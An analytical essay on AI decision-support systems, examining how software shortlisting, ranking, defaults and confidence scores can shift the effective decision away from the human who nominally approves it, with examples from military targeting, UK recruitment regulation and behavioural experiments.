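# When an AI System's Advice Becomes the Decision

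## What decision-support systems do, and what it means to decide

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information, forecasts, rankings or recommendations for a choice that the person formally makes. The first ones date from the 1970s and relied on intricate decision trees (Wood, Robbins et al., *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). Developers have since moved from writing rules by hand towards training systems on large volumes of data. Armed forces and hospitals use such systems, and a person still signs at the end. The nominal decider is the person whose approval formally counts as the decision. The effective decision is the step that actually settles the outcome, whoever approves it afterwards. Software can make the effective decision before the nominal decider signs.

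In a hypothetical case, a system screens 200 candidate sites for a field hospital or an air strike and shows an officer five of them in ranked order. It marks one "recommended" and adds a confidence figure and a short summary. The officer has three minutes to respond, and nothing happens without the officer's approval. The officer may choose any of the five or refuse them all, but never sees the other 195. Over 100 such cases, the officer approves the recommended site in 95, which raises the question of who made the decision.

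### Describing, predicting and prescribing

Blanchard and Bruun (2025) set out three functions of decision support in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. A system may do any or all of them. It can describe, by filtering information and flagging what seems relevant; predict, for instance, where enemy troops will move; and prescribe, by presenting a best course of action or nominating a target. The officer's system describes with its summary and prescribes with its mark. It also predicts if the confidence figure is a forecast of how well the site will serve.

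Prescriptive systems leave the human the least to do. Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, made this point on an expert panel that Woodcock (2023) reports in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*. When software detects objects in satellite images, its findings pass through people who can catch the errors, but people have much less chance to do so when it selects actions. Blanchard and Bruun note that even a descriptive system that only sorts potential targets by priority affects which ones its user looks at.

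Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once someone has activated it. If it mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it will attack the civilian unless something stops it. The same mistake in a decision-support system does harm only if a human believes the output and acts on it. Klaudia Klonowska, an international lawyer on Woodcock's panel, said the difference is that a decision-making system has a link from its data processing to the physical means of carrying out the decision, while a support system needs a human to supply that link.

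Whether a system only advises or also acts can depend on its settings. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's category can depend more on its configuration and rules of engagement than on the machine. In the invented example of the officer, 95 of the 100 outcomes would have been the same if someone had set the system to act on its own recommendations.

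Frank Whitworth, director of the US agency that runs the Maven targeting software, gave the usual assurance when he called it a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker" (quoted by Nadibaidze in *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making*). This may well be right as a description of who turns a decision into action, but it leaves open how much of the choice remained by the time that person acted. Even the word "support" presumes that the software strengthens the human role, an assumption that Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) decline to make in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*.

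### The steps of a decision

Herbert Simon, whose work shaped the study of management decisions, divided decisions into phases. *Understanding the Legacy of Herbert Simon to Decision Support Systems* (Pomerol and Adam, 2008) lists four: intelligence, design, choice and review. A five-step division shows more clearly what remained for the officer, because it separates choosing from authorising.

| Step | In the example | Who does it |
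|---|---|---|
| Finding options | 200 sites become five | The system |
| Gathering evidence | The files become a summary and a confidence figure | The system |
| Weighing | The five get a rank order | The system; the officer may redo it from the screen |
| Choosing | One site gets the mark | The system proposes; the officer goes along in 95 cases and departs in five |
| Authorising | The approval takes effect | The officer |

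Authorising is the only step that certainly belongs to the officer. Weighing and choosing belong to the officer to the extent that the officer repeats them. Three minutes allows 36 seconds for each of the five sites, or less than a second for each of all 200.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out the standard engineering model for grading such divisions of labour, in which the degree of automation can differ from stage to stage. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review that applies the model to farm robots, describes the model's ten-point scale for the decision and action stages. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 4 the machine proposes an option and the human is free to take another. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the machine goes ahead, and at level 10 the machine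 acts alone. The officer's system is at level 4 for the choice.

The level of automation is much higher earlier in the process. *Algorithms in the court*, a survey study of how fair people find automation at each stage of a judge's work, grades information gathering separately. Automation at this stage is "high" if the computer gathers, filters and prioritises what the human sees, and "full" if it does so without displaying anything. The officer's system is at "high" for the five sites on the screen and in effect at "full" for the 195 others. A single label such as "human in the loop" hides these differences.

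*Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) defines a decision point more exactly, as a triple (*X*, *I*, *J*): the options *X*, the information *I* available at the time, and a criterion *J* for evaluating the options. A decider is any map from *I* to *X*, and may be a human, a fixed rule or a language model. The officer is a decider whose *X* is the five sites plus refusal, and whose *I* is what the screen shows. The software is also a decider, at an earlier point where *X* held 200 sites, and its output determines both the *X* and the *I* that the officer gets. The paper calls the point at which a decision's outcome becomes fixed its "binding time". This was the screening for the 195 discarded sites and the approval for the other five. But if the officer would have approved whatever carried the mark, the outcome for those five was fixed when the mark appeared.

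All this assumes that a decision can be located. Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995) doubted this for organisations in general. They argued that research on decision making had got stuck on the assumption that decisions are identifiable and come out of processes that can be isolated. Their doubt has some force here, because the cut-off that removed the 195 may go back to a design meeting months earlier, where nobody had any of these sites in mind. But we can still ask who performed the steps of a decision even if the steps were not separate events.

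### Three accounts of the decider

On the **formal authority** account, the decider is whoever has the standing to approve or refuse. Its great merit is that it gives a definite answer in advance, without anyone having to reconstruct what a person was thinking. The power to refuse is also real when nobody uses it. The officer was the only person in the example who could have stopped the 100 sites. The US government defended this view in the 1930s, when livestock agencies in Kansas City challenged maximum rates set by the Secretary of Agriculture, alleging that the Secretary had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence. The government replied that letting parties look behind an official's signature might paralyse administration, and that it was enough for officials to "take full legal responsibility for their decisions" (argument printed with the U.S. Supreme Court's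 *Morgan v. United States*, 1936). Many people who work with these systems see themselves in the same way. "We make the final call", a clinician says in *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers' needs.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the official right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever controls information and initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers still sign off on the decision. A worker in *From Tool to Agent* describes a similar workplace, where the AI recommendation "becomes the starting point".

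Perhaps the decider is the one on whom the outcome depends. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats human authority as effective only if human choices shape what happens. When a doctor disputes a diagnosis, for instance, the system must accept the correction and the corrected result must take effect. *Conceptualizing Automated Decision-Making in Organizational Contexts* judges whether a decision is automated by how far the algorithm determines the final choice, so using an algorithm along the way is not enough.

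The strongest form of the account concerns what the officer would have chosen if the recommendation had been different. Suppose someone secretly moves the mark from the first site to the third. The mark was settling the choice if the officer now approves the third site, and the officer was settling it if they still choose the first. The agreement rate of 95 in 100 is consistent with either possibility, because a careful officer with an excellent system would nearly always agree with it. An override, meaning a choice that departs from the recommendation, shows that the officer made a difference, but agreement does not show that the officer made none. The test is unnecessary for the 195 missing sites, because the officer could not have restored any of them from that screen.

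One problem with this account is that a person can change outcomes without considering anything, as an officer would by rolling a die to choose which five sites in every hundred to refuse. Another is that many people would count as deciders, including the engineer who set the cut-off and the commander who wrote the criteria.

**Judging the reasons.** The die-rolling officer suggests that deciding means settling a question on reasons one has weighed oneself. On this account, a signature without that weighing only records somebody else's conclusion. The U.S. Supreme Court took this view in the stockyard case. The statute required a "full hearing", and the Court would not accept that one official could examine the evidence while another, who had not considered it, made the findings. It reasoned that courts defer to an official's findings of fact only because they assume the official has considered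 the evidence and drawn an honest conclusion from it. "The one who decides must hear," the Court wrote. Because it had only an allegation that the official had not considered the evidence, it sent the case back for the government to answer.

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), written with research laboratories in mind, treats approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and the objections, request further checks, and genuinely override or escalate. The officer can override, but it is doubtful that three minutes and a summary allow for the rest. The software does not make the judgement in the officer's place. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross told Woodcock's panel that an algorithm's output is never equivalent to a human legal judgement and is at most a technical proxy that supports one. For example, a system can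 recognise the shape of a tank without determining whether an attack on it would be lawful at that moment.

Judgement alone is not enough to make a decision either. An analyst who carefully studied and judged all 200 files, but had no power to approve any of them, has not decided anything.

In each of the 95 cases, the officer glanced at the mark and approved the site, and would have approved any other site that carried it. The officer decided under the formal authority account, the software and the people who set its criteria decided under the difference-making account, and nobody decided under the judgement account. If the officer had instead compared the five summaries, doubted the marked site, called for its file and come back satisfied, the log entry would be the same, but the officer would have exercised judgement. The officer would also have made a difference if a worse file would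 have led to another choice. The term "effective decision" follows the difference-making account because it concerns what settled the outcome. The other two accounts are still useful, because formal authority identifies someone who can be called to answer, and judgement is the only one of the three that guards against an approval nobody has thought about.

### Human staff and software

Long before computers, staff drew up shortlists and wrote summaries for superiors who lacked the time to do it themselves. In 1936 the U.S. Supreme Court accepted this practice, saying that assistants may make inquiries and competent subordinates may sift and analyse the evidence, provided the officer who decides then considers and appraises it.

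The same litigation returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), over a later order. The record now had 1,340 printed pages and thousands of pages of exhibits, and the agencies' lawyers had questioned the Secretary at trial about how he had studied it and which subordinates he had consulted. The Court found that he had handled the record much as judges handle such records, and said he should never have been questioned about it. Officials still had a duty to judge for themselves, but outsiders could hardly check whether they had done so. Anyone who thinks that the officer's system takes the decision away from the officer has to explain why relying on a good staff would not do the same.

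Speed and scale are part of the explanation. While a staff spends a week screening 200 sites, its superior also has that week to consider the decision, and the staff cannot send up 50 shortlists a day. Software removes the staff's delay but does not make the superior any faster at judging the results. Nadibaidze cites accounts from the war in Gaza in which Israeli forces generated targets in unprecedented numbers and people appeared to approve them within seconds, without considering whether they were right. Those accounts come from investigative journalism, and outsiders can rarely establish what part a system played in a particular strike. But the argument about speed and scale does not depend on them. Klonowska made the general point that having one hour, three or five changes how a user can interact with the system.

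Opacity is a harder case, because human advisers are opaque too. Older decision-support software was often less so. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a formula that computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same input always yields the same output, and anyone can redo the calculation. With a learned model, the path from input to output is often difficult to follow. A superior cannot see into a subordinate's mind either, but can question the subordinate, who sometimes objects without being asked. In the stockyard case, an official who read the proposed order wrote a memorandum urging points in the agencies' favour, which the Secretary received but disregarded. The officer's screen shows no such objections. Designers could add something similar, and Jurriaan van Diggelen, a researcher at the Dutch institute TNO, suggested to Woodcock's panel that systems present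 the pros and cons of several actions. However, explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of humans and machines, according to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*.

People come to trust an AI adviser much as they come to trust a human one. Van Diggelen compared an AI system to a new employee, who gets more freedom after doing a few assignments well. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) describes how users who see a system as more competent than themselves can begin to defer to it, which gives it informal authority. Deferring to a competent adviser is often sensible, but it can gradually become automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it as much as the evidence warrants.

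The largest change may be that many decision-makers rely on the same system. Suppose 100 officers each have a separate staff, and each staff has an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly discarding a certain kind of site. On average, ten officers will never see such sites, and the other ninety may notice that something is wrong. If all 100 officers instead use the same software, with the same one-in-ten chance of having that flaw, the average number who miss those sites is still ten, but either every officer sees them or none does. An officer who consults a colleague gets no independent check, because the colleague's list came from the same software.

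Sharing an adviser also concentrates the power to change it, which *Defining AI-Native Systems* separates from the question of who decides in a given case. Whoever adjusts the cut-off or the ranking does so for 100 officers at once. No single member of a human staff has had that reach. The person making the change may work for the supplier. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* warns that providers may keep more influence over their systems than they publicly acknowledge, while the people operating them bear a disproportionate share of the responsibility when something fails.

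## Choosing which options the human sees

Option pre-selection means choosing which options the nominal decider sees. It starts with generating candidates, such as the officer's 200 sites. A site left off that list cannot be chosen, however good it is. The software then scores each candidate, and a cut-off determines which ones make the shortlist.

A system that always shows the best five sites, as the officer's does, leaves out seven good ones on a day with twelve and includes three poor ones on a day with two. Requiring a minimum score keeps out the poor sites but can leave the screen empty. Designers can also show every site within a set distance of the top score, which gives a long list when the scores are close and a short one when a single site is well ahead.

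Hiring software works in much the same way. In *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains that an employer's system looks for certain words, skills or qualifications and may score, rank or filter applications. An application that falls below a threshold may be rejected "before a human recruiter can review it". That is a decision against the applicant, even if no person chose to reject them. A manager may later weigh candidates carefully, but only those whose applications remain.

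A cut-off also turns small differences in score into all-or-nothing results. In early 2026 the campaign group Privacy International tested two hiring platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and reported the results in *Humanless Resources*. It set up ten identical job listings and sent each an applicant with the same CV. Both platforms gave identical CVs different scores, and on Talenteria the gaps were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. Both also gave higher scores to generic CVs written by ChatGPT than to human-written ones, although the ChatGPT versions lacked the names of employers and universities. Two products can't represent the whole market, but the test shows that an applicant may be excluded partly by chance and might have got through on another run.

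### A free choice among five

Suppose the officer could study all 200 files without a time limit in each of 100 cases, and we compared the officer's choices with the system's shortlists. In 80 cases, the chosen site is among the five on the shortlist. In the other 20, the system has already ruled it out. An officer who sees only the shortlist in those 20 cases may spend an hour on the five files, reject the marked site and pick the fourth, but still can't pick the site they would have chosen from all 200.

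None of this would be visible in the approval log. All 20 cases could be among the 95 approvals, or some could be among the five overrides. An override looks like evidence of independence even when the officer is only picking a second-best site because the best one is missing from the options.

A shortlist can rule out the officer's choice without doing harm, since the officer might have chosen badly. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that give a person a short list of possible answers and require a choice from it. In its basic model, the list does harm when the person would have been right alone and the right answer is not on the list. If the officer's own choice was the best site in six of the 20 cases, the shortlist did harm in 6% of cases but overruled the officer in 20%.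 Someone who cares only about results will weigh those six cases against the ones where the shortlist kept the officer from a mistake, but all 20 matter to the question of who decided.

The researchers tested the idea on distorted photographs that people had to sort into 16 categories. Every setting that shortened the list caused some errors that people would not have made alone. The most accurate settings did so in more than 1% of cases, so a designer who tunes a shortlist only for average accuracy accepts some of these errors.

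### What control of the list is worth

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) presents a political science model of how much power lies in making proposals. The model was developed with local school budgets in mind. An official, the "agenda setter", proposes a level of spending, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law sets in advance.

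In a simplified version, there is one chooser, whose ideal spending level is 50 and who dislikes overshooting as much as undershooting. The fallback is 20, which is 30 too low, so the chooser will accept any proposal up to 80, which is 30 too high. (At exactly 80 the chooser is indifferent but is assumed to accept.) An official who wants as much spending as possible therefore proposes 80 and gets it. With a fallback of 40 the official gets only 60, and with a fallback of 0, 100. For fallbacks up to 50, the result is twice the ideal minus the fallback.

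The original model has many voters and does not need the symmetry. In that model, when the fallback is below the median voter's ideal, lowering it further never reduces the budget that passes and may raise it. A large majority of voters may therefore be better off if the official can impose some tax without asking them, because the official can then no longer threaten them with no spending at all.

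The chooser in this model ends up 30 away from the ideal without being deceived. The chooser knows the proposal and the fallback, votes freely and holds a veto. For the officer, the fallback is to refuse all five sites. The officer will accept almost any list if refusing means no field hospital tonight, but can be choosy if it means waiting an hour for a new list. Having five options helps only if they differ in ways the officer cares about. In the numerical example, five proposals between 76 and 80 are hardly better than a single proposal of 80, but replacing one of them with a proposal of 55 would let the chooser get within 5 of the ideal.

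The model assumes a proposer who wants something different from the chooser and knows what the chooser will accept. Rosenthal himself wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. Software has no budget to enlarge, but the people who write its scoring formula might give more weight to cost than the officer would, and software trained on past approvals can roughly predict what officers will accept.

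A good fallback may also protect a group less than it protects one person. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who makes a series of proposals, adapting each to the results of earlier votes. Under a condition that holds in many rich policy settings, the setter gets their favourite outcome whatever the initial default. The setter can look for a different majority at each step, which might also be possible with a committee but not with a single officer whose preferences are settled.

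Whoever makes the list can also influence the choice by adding an option. Suppose site A is 10 minutes from the main road and has room for 40 beds, while site B is 30 minutes away and has room for 80. The officer finds it hard to choose. Then the list maker adds site C, which is 35 minutes away and has room for 70 beds. C is worse than B in both respects, but it has room for more beds than A. Hardly anyone would choose C, yet adding it tends to draw people towards B, which is now clearly better than one of the alternatives. Psychologists call this the decoy effect. It can sway the officer even though A and B haven't changed and the officer has seen every relevant fact.

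Decoys can arise by accident. A system that always shows the five highest scores may well fill the list with slightly worse near-copies of the leading site. These make the choice look wide while pushing the officer towards the leading site.

### Recruitment in the United Kingdom

On 31 March 2026 the ICO published *Recruitment rewired*, a report on how employers use automated hiring tools. The regulator had contacted 37 employers, meeting 16 by video and corresponding with the other 21, and had reviewed documents such as privacy notices and risk assessments (*Introduction*). Most of the employers thought the rules on automated decisions were unlikely to cover what they did, but the ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 were probably making automated decisions about candidates.

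These figures don't measure how common the practice is among British employers, because the ICO picked employers that seemed likely to use such tools, partly from customer stories on suppliers' websites. Participation was voluntary, and the ICO says its work was neither an audit nor an investigation. An employer with something to hide could have kept quiet, so the evidence may make employers look better than an inspection would have.

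In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports that employers generally required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select by hand who went through to the next stage. The employers therefore called the tools decision support. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Some managers approved low scores without considering whether they were right, and in some cases nobody intervened at all. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

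In one ICO case study, a tool labels each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can see every label and every candidate's answers and has been trained to review them all, but concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions under UK law, although a person clicked the button each time.

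One process can contain both human and automated decisions. In a hypothetical example, software rates 30 of 300 applicants green, 70 amber and 200 red. The manager carefully reads the applications of the 30 greens and 35 of the ambers, then invites ten people to interview. The manager chose those ten, but the software rejected the 200 reds. The employer who calls the tool decision support is right about the ten, and a red candidate who complains of being rejected by a machine is also right. Asking whether the process as a whole was automated makes little sense, because the answer differs from one applicant to the next.

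The red candidates' answers were visible on the screen, unlike the officer's 195 missing sites. Software can therefore determine which options are excluded without hiding any of them, as long as the human has a reason not to look at the excluded ones.

Busy managers have always rejected most applications after a few seconds, and a quick human rejection is not necessarily better than an automated one. But a manager who skims a CV for ten seconds at least reacts to something in it, rather than to a red label showing a conclusion the software has already drawn. The ICO does not accept that choosing the criteria and weights is enough human involvement, because that work happens long before anyone applies and cannot change the result for a particular person.

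### When a shorter list gives better results

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a shortlist can help the person choosing from it, although the shortlists discussed so far seemed to do the opposite. In the study, 1,600 people recruited online each played ten rounds of a game about fighting a wildfire. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player puts out the fire on one burning tile, while fire on the others may spread to neighbouring tiles. The aim is to keep as many tiles as possible from catching fire.

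The researchers first trained an AI system on 150,000 simulated games. At each step it gives every burning tile a value, which estimates how well the game will go if the player puts out that tile. The support system rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. It then lets the player choose only among tiles whose value comes within a margin, written *ε*, of the highest. If four tiles have values of 1.00, 0.94, 0.80 and 0.40 and *ε* is 0.1, the player can choose between the first two. The remaining burning tiles stay visible but faded, and the player cannot click on them. With *ε* at 1 the player can choose any burning tile, and with *ε* at 0 there is almost never a choice. (The system also adds a small random boost to every value but the highest, so that results change smoothly as *ε* changes.)

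To find the best margin, the researchers tested margins across the whole range, with 400 games at each, and concentrated on those up to 0.3 because simulations had indicated the best one would be there. They also designed a search method that needs fewer games. It divides the range into intervals, tests the midpoint of each, drops the intervals that do clearly worse than the best one, then halves the rest and repeats the test. This method found the best margin when they ran it on the experiment's data.

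At that setting, players scored 29.65% better than people playing without help and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone. Scores were based on the number of tiles that caught fire, with later losses counting slightly less. The AI alone also beat unaided players by a wide margin, so the small gain over the AI is more interesting. By the AI's own estimates, a player who picked at random among the permitted tiles would be expected to do worse than the AI's first choice. The players did better, so their choices were probably guided by something that the AI's estimates didn't reflect.

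The researchers point out that this was a single toy game. Picking the best of several dozen settings also tends to overstate slightly how well the best one performs, although several settings beat both the human and the AI. Even so, the experiment seriously challenges the view that narrowing a person's options must make the result worse.

The players did not make the decisions alone. If ten tiles are burning and the system allows two, the software has ruled out eight and the player chooses between the remaining two. The gain came from taking choices away from people who often chose badly. The researchers describe *ε* as controlling the "level of human agency", and they chose its value by looking at the scores. A hospital or an army could reasonably let software make part of the decision because the results are better, but that is different from saying that a human decides.

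The trade-off is also harder to check outside a game. The researchers could tune *ε* because every round produced a score and everyone agreed that the aim was to save trees. An employer never learns how the 200 red candidates would have done in the job. Its records cover only the performance of the people it hired, so it can't use them to tell whether the cut-off is too strict and wrongly turns people away.

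### Remedies for hidden exclusions

The case of the red candidates suggests that giving the human access to the excluded options achieves little by itself, and the officer with three minutes can't read another 195 files. It would be more useful to show the few sites just below the cut-off and count the other exclusions by reason. If the screen shows that 90 sites lack road access and 60 are too close to the front line, the officer can review two rules instead of 150 sites, and may know that a new road opened last week. This works when the exclusions follow from rules that a person can understand, but a single score from a learned model gives the officer much less to review.

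Organisations can also check a sample of the rejected applications. Suppose ten of the 200 red candidates deserved an interview. If a second manager reads 20 of the 200 applications, picked at random and shown without their labels, the manager has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the ten. That could alert the employer to a problem, but the other 180 applications would still go unread. The ICO wants human involvement to cover every candidate if an employer relies on it, so checking a sample would not make the other rejections human decisions.

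For the officer's system, it is better to sample whole cases than single sites, because a discarded site picked at random will almost never be the one the officer would have chosen. Another officer could take ten past cases and choose one site in each from all 200 files, without seeing the shortlist. If the shortlist leaves out the officer's choice in 20% of cases, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten choices will be missing from its shortlist.

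Straitouri and colleagues use this kind of check to set the cut-off. Before anyone uses the system, people answer a sample of cases without help, and the designer counts the cases they got right but where the proposed list would have left out the right answer. With 99 sample cases and a 5% limit on harm, a setting passes with no more than four such cases. The method assumes that a person who finds the right answer in a long list would also find it in a shorter list that still contains it. No experiment can verify this for individual choices, and the decoy effect gives a reason to doubt it, since removing an inferior option can change which of the others a person prefers. Experiments can check a weaker assumption about averages, but under that assumption the method gives only a range for the harm, often a wide one.

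Another remedy is to let the human go beyond the list. This solves the whole problem in the agenda-setter model, because a chooser who can add a proposal of 50 no longer has to accept 80. The experimental evidence is less encouraging. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, had 2,751 people label distorted photographs using a list of likely answers. Some had to choose from the list, while others could also click "Other" and give a different answer. Those restricted to the list were more accurate across the whole range of useful settings. People could gain from the extra freedom only if they knew when the list was wrong, and apparently they often did not.

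These results are consistent if the value of being able to choose an option outside the list depends on what the human knows and wants. The people labelling photographs wanted the same thing as the system's designers, and the software was right about 85% of the time, against 76% for people without help. Being able to choose outside the list is worth more, and who made the decision matters most, when the human has information that the software lacks, such as what a patient has just told a doctor, or when whoever built the list had a different aim.

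Employers who cannot review every rejection can instead admit that the software makes the decision. The law firm DLA Piper calls human review of each candidate a high bar and expects that many employers will in practice have to do this. They must then tell candidates about the automation, let them put their case, and provide a human review to those who ask for one. The advantage is that the people with the strongest reason to look for mistakes can do so, provided they know that they can ask for a review. When the officer's system discards a hospital site, nobody appeals, so an army that uses it has to look for the missing sites itself.

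## Ranking, defaults and recommendations

Even if the officer's shortlist of five sites is sound, the order of the sites, the "recommended" mark and the confidence figure can change which one the officer picks, without removing any option or changing any fact about the sites.

Order matters because people often choose before they have read everything. If each file takes a minute, an officer with three minutes reads only the first three of the five. An officer with more time may still stop at the first site that seems good enough. If the second and fourth sites would both pass, the officer takes the second, but would take the fourth if the list were reversed. A high rate of first-place choices doesn't prove that order has this effect, because a good ranking puts the best site first. An organisation can test for the effect by shuffling the five sites at random for some officers. If order has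 no effect, each position should get about 20% of those officers' choices, so a share well above that for the top position comes from the position itself.

### Defaults and the dispute over nudges

A default is the option that takes effect, or is already marked, unless the human acts to change it. The first kind is stronger. If a system goes ahead unless someone vetoes it within a minute, a distracted officer gets the default by doing nothing. The officer in the example has to click, so the mark only saves the work of comparing options. Workplace habit can also turn a mark into a default, as it did in some management jobs in *From Tool to Agent*.

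Psychologists have studied defaults as one kind of "nudge", a change in how options are presented that leaves people free to choose any of them. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* pools 14 results on defaults and finds an average effect of *d* = 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 1.00), where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. If half of people would choose an option anyway, a common conversion implies that making it the default raises that share to about 74%. The interval converts to a range from 58% to 86%, so the effect could be anywhere from modest to very strong.

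Even these figures may be too high. Journals prefer striking results, so small studies that find an effect by chance get published while similar studies that find nothing do not. The dispute over this bias centres on a much larger meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues, which draws on more than 200 studies and 440 effect sizes, according to *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*. Mertens and colleagues found moderate publication bias but still concluded that nudging works in many settings. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected the same data for the bias and found no remaining evidence of an effect. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also read the data much less favourably than Mertens and colleagues did.

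The correction applies to an average over very different interventions, and some may work even if the average is close to zero. Defaults are a good candidate because some of their effect comes from people who do nothing and so get the default. That argument is weaker for a marked option that the user still has to click. An experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives more direct evidence on AI suggestions. Its 2,784 participants annotated material with AI help, and they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. The designers of the officer's system should therefore care how many more clicks it takes to choose the fourth site than to accept the marked one.

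### Confidence scores

A confidence figure is useful if it tends to be higher when the system is right than when it is wrong. Two systems might each be right in 66 of 100 cases. One shows "80% confident" every time, so the officer can't tell which cases to check. The other shows high figures mostly for its 66 right answers and low figures mostly for its 34 mistakes, so the officer can spend the three minutes on the cases with low figures.

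*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones. The study measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. When that chance was 0.1 higher, the human and AI together beat the better of the two working alone by about two percentage points more. This may help explain why confidence scores have a mixed record in practice. A score that doesn't track the system's mistakes can still make people trust the system more, and they can't see the problem on the screen.

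### One recommendation and the standard of evidence

An officer who sees five unmarked sites has to compare them to find the best. Once one of them is marked, it is easier to check only whether anything is wrong with that site. An adequate site can pass that check even when one of the other four is better.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested whether a recommendation changes how much evidence people want before they say yes. They analysed results from 290 people recruited online in the UK. Participants looked at sets of 16 words, some deliberately misleading, and judged whether a particular theme was present. They did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. One group had no help, one got only a recommendation, one got a recommendation with an explanation, and one got a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group had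 "hypothesis-driven" support, which let them explore the evidence and its uncertainty but recommended nothing. The researchers used GPT-4 for the AI output and set it up to be right 70% of the time.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. To look beneath it, the researchers used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell true from false from how readily they say "true". If *H* is the share of real themes that a person accepts, *F* is the share of false ones, and *Z* converts a share into standard units on a bell curve, then

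- sensitivity is *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*), and
- the threshold is *c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

A lower *c* means that the person needs less evidence to say yes.

Suppose two analysts each examine 50 guilty and 50 innocent suspects, and both have a sensitivity of 1. The cautious one has a threshold of 0.25 and flags 30 of the guilty and 11 of the innocent. The other has a threshold of −0.25 and flags 39 of the guilty and 20 of the innocent. Both are right about 69 of the 100 suspects, but the second analyst flags nine more guilty people and nine more innocent ones.

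In the experiment, the unaided group had a threshold of 1.16. A plain recommendation lowered it by 0.19, a recommendation with an explanation by 0.34, and one with exploration tools by 0.21. The hypothesis-driven group differed from the unaided group by only 0.09, which could be chance. People who got a plain or explained recommendation also lowered their thresholds between the practice and test rounds. They were also faster. A judgement took 28.9 seconds on average with a plain recommendation and 48.5 with hypothesis-driven support. Knowing more about the task made people better at it but did not prevent the shift in threshold. The participants were all lay people, so we can infer little about professionals.

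"Bias" may be too strong a word for the result. A threshold of zero favours neither answer, and every group stayed well above it, so the recommendations made very cautious people somewhat less cautious. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. But if an army or a police force has decided how much evidence it wants before acting, its software could change that standard without the change showing up in the accuracy figures.

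### When deferring makes sense

It can be reasonable to want less evidence once an adviser has spoken. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) shows why someone with full power to refuse may sensibly approve almost everything. In its model, a principal has the formal right to choose a project, and an agent investigates the options and proposes one. With probability *E*, the principal learns what every project is worth, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent learns the same with probability *e*. Some projects are so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing.

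If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If she is uninformed and the agent is informed, she approves the agent's proposal, because any other choice would be a guess. The agent then has real authority, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

Suppose the officer is the principal and is informed with probability *E* = 0.2, and the software is the agent and is informed with probability *e* = 0.9. Over 100 cases, the officer decides on their own information in 20. The software has real authority in 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72. In the other eight, neither is informed and nothing happens.

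The approval log gives a different impression because it doesn't show which approvals drew on the officer's own knowledge. Suppose the officer and the software would prefer the same site in 80% of cases when both are informed. Both are informed in 18 of the 100 cases, so the officer agrees with the software in about 14 of these and overrides it in about four. The log therefore shows roughly 86 approvals, made up of these 14 and another 72 that didn't draw on the officer's own knowledge.

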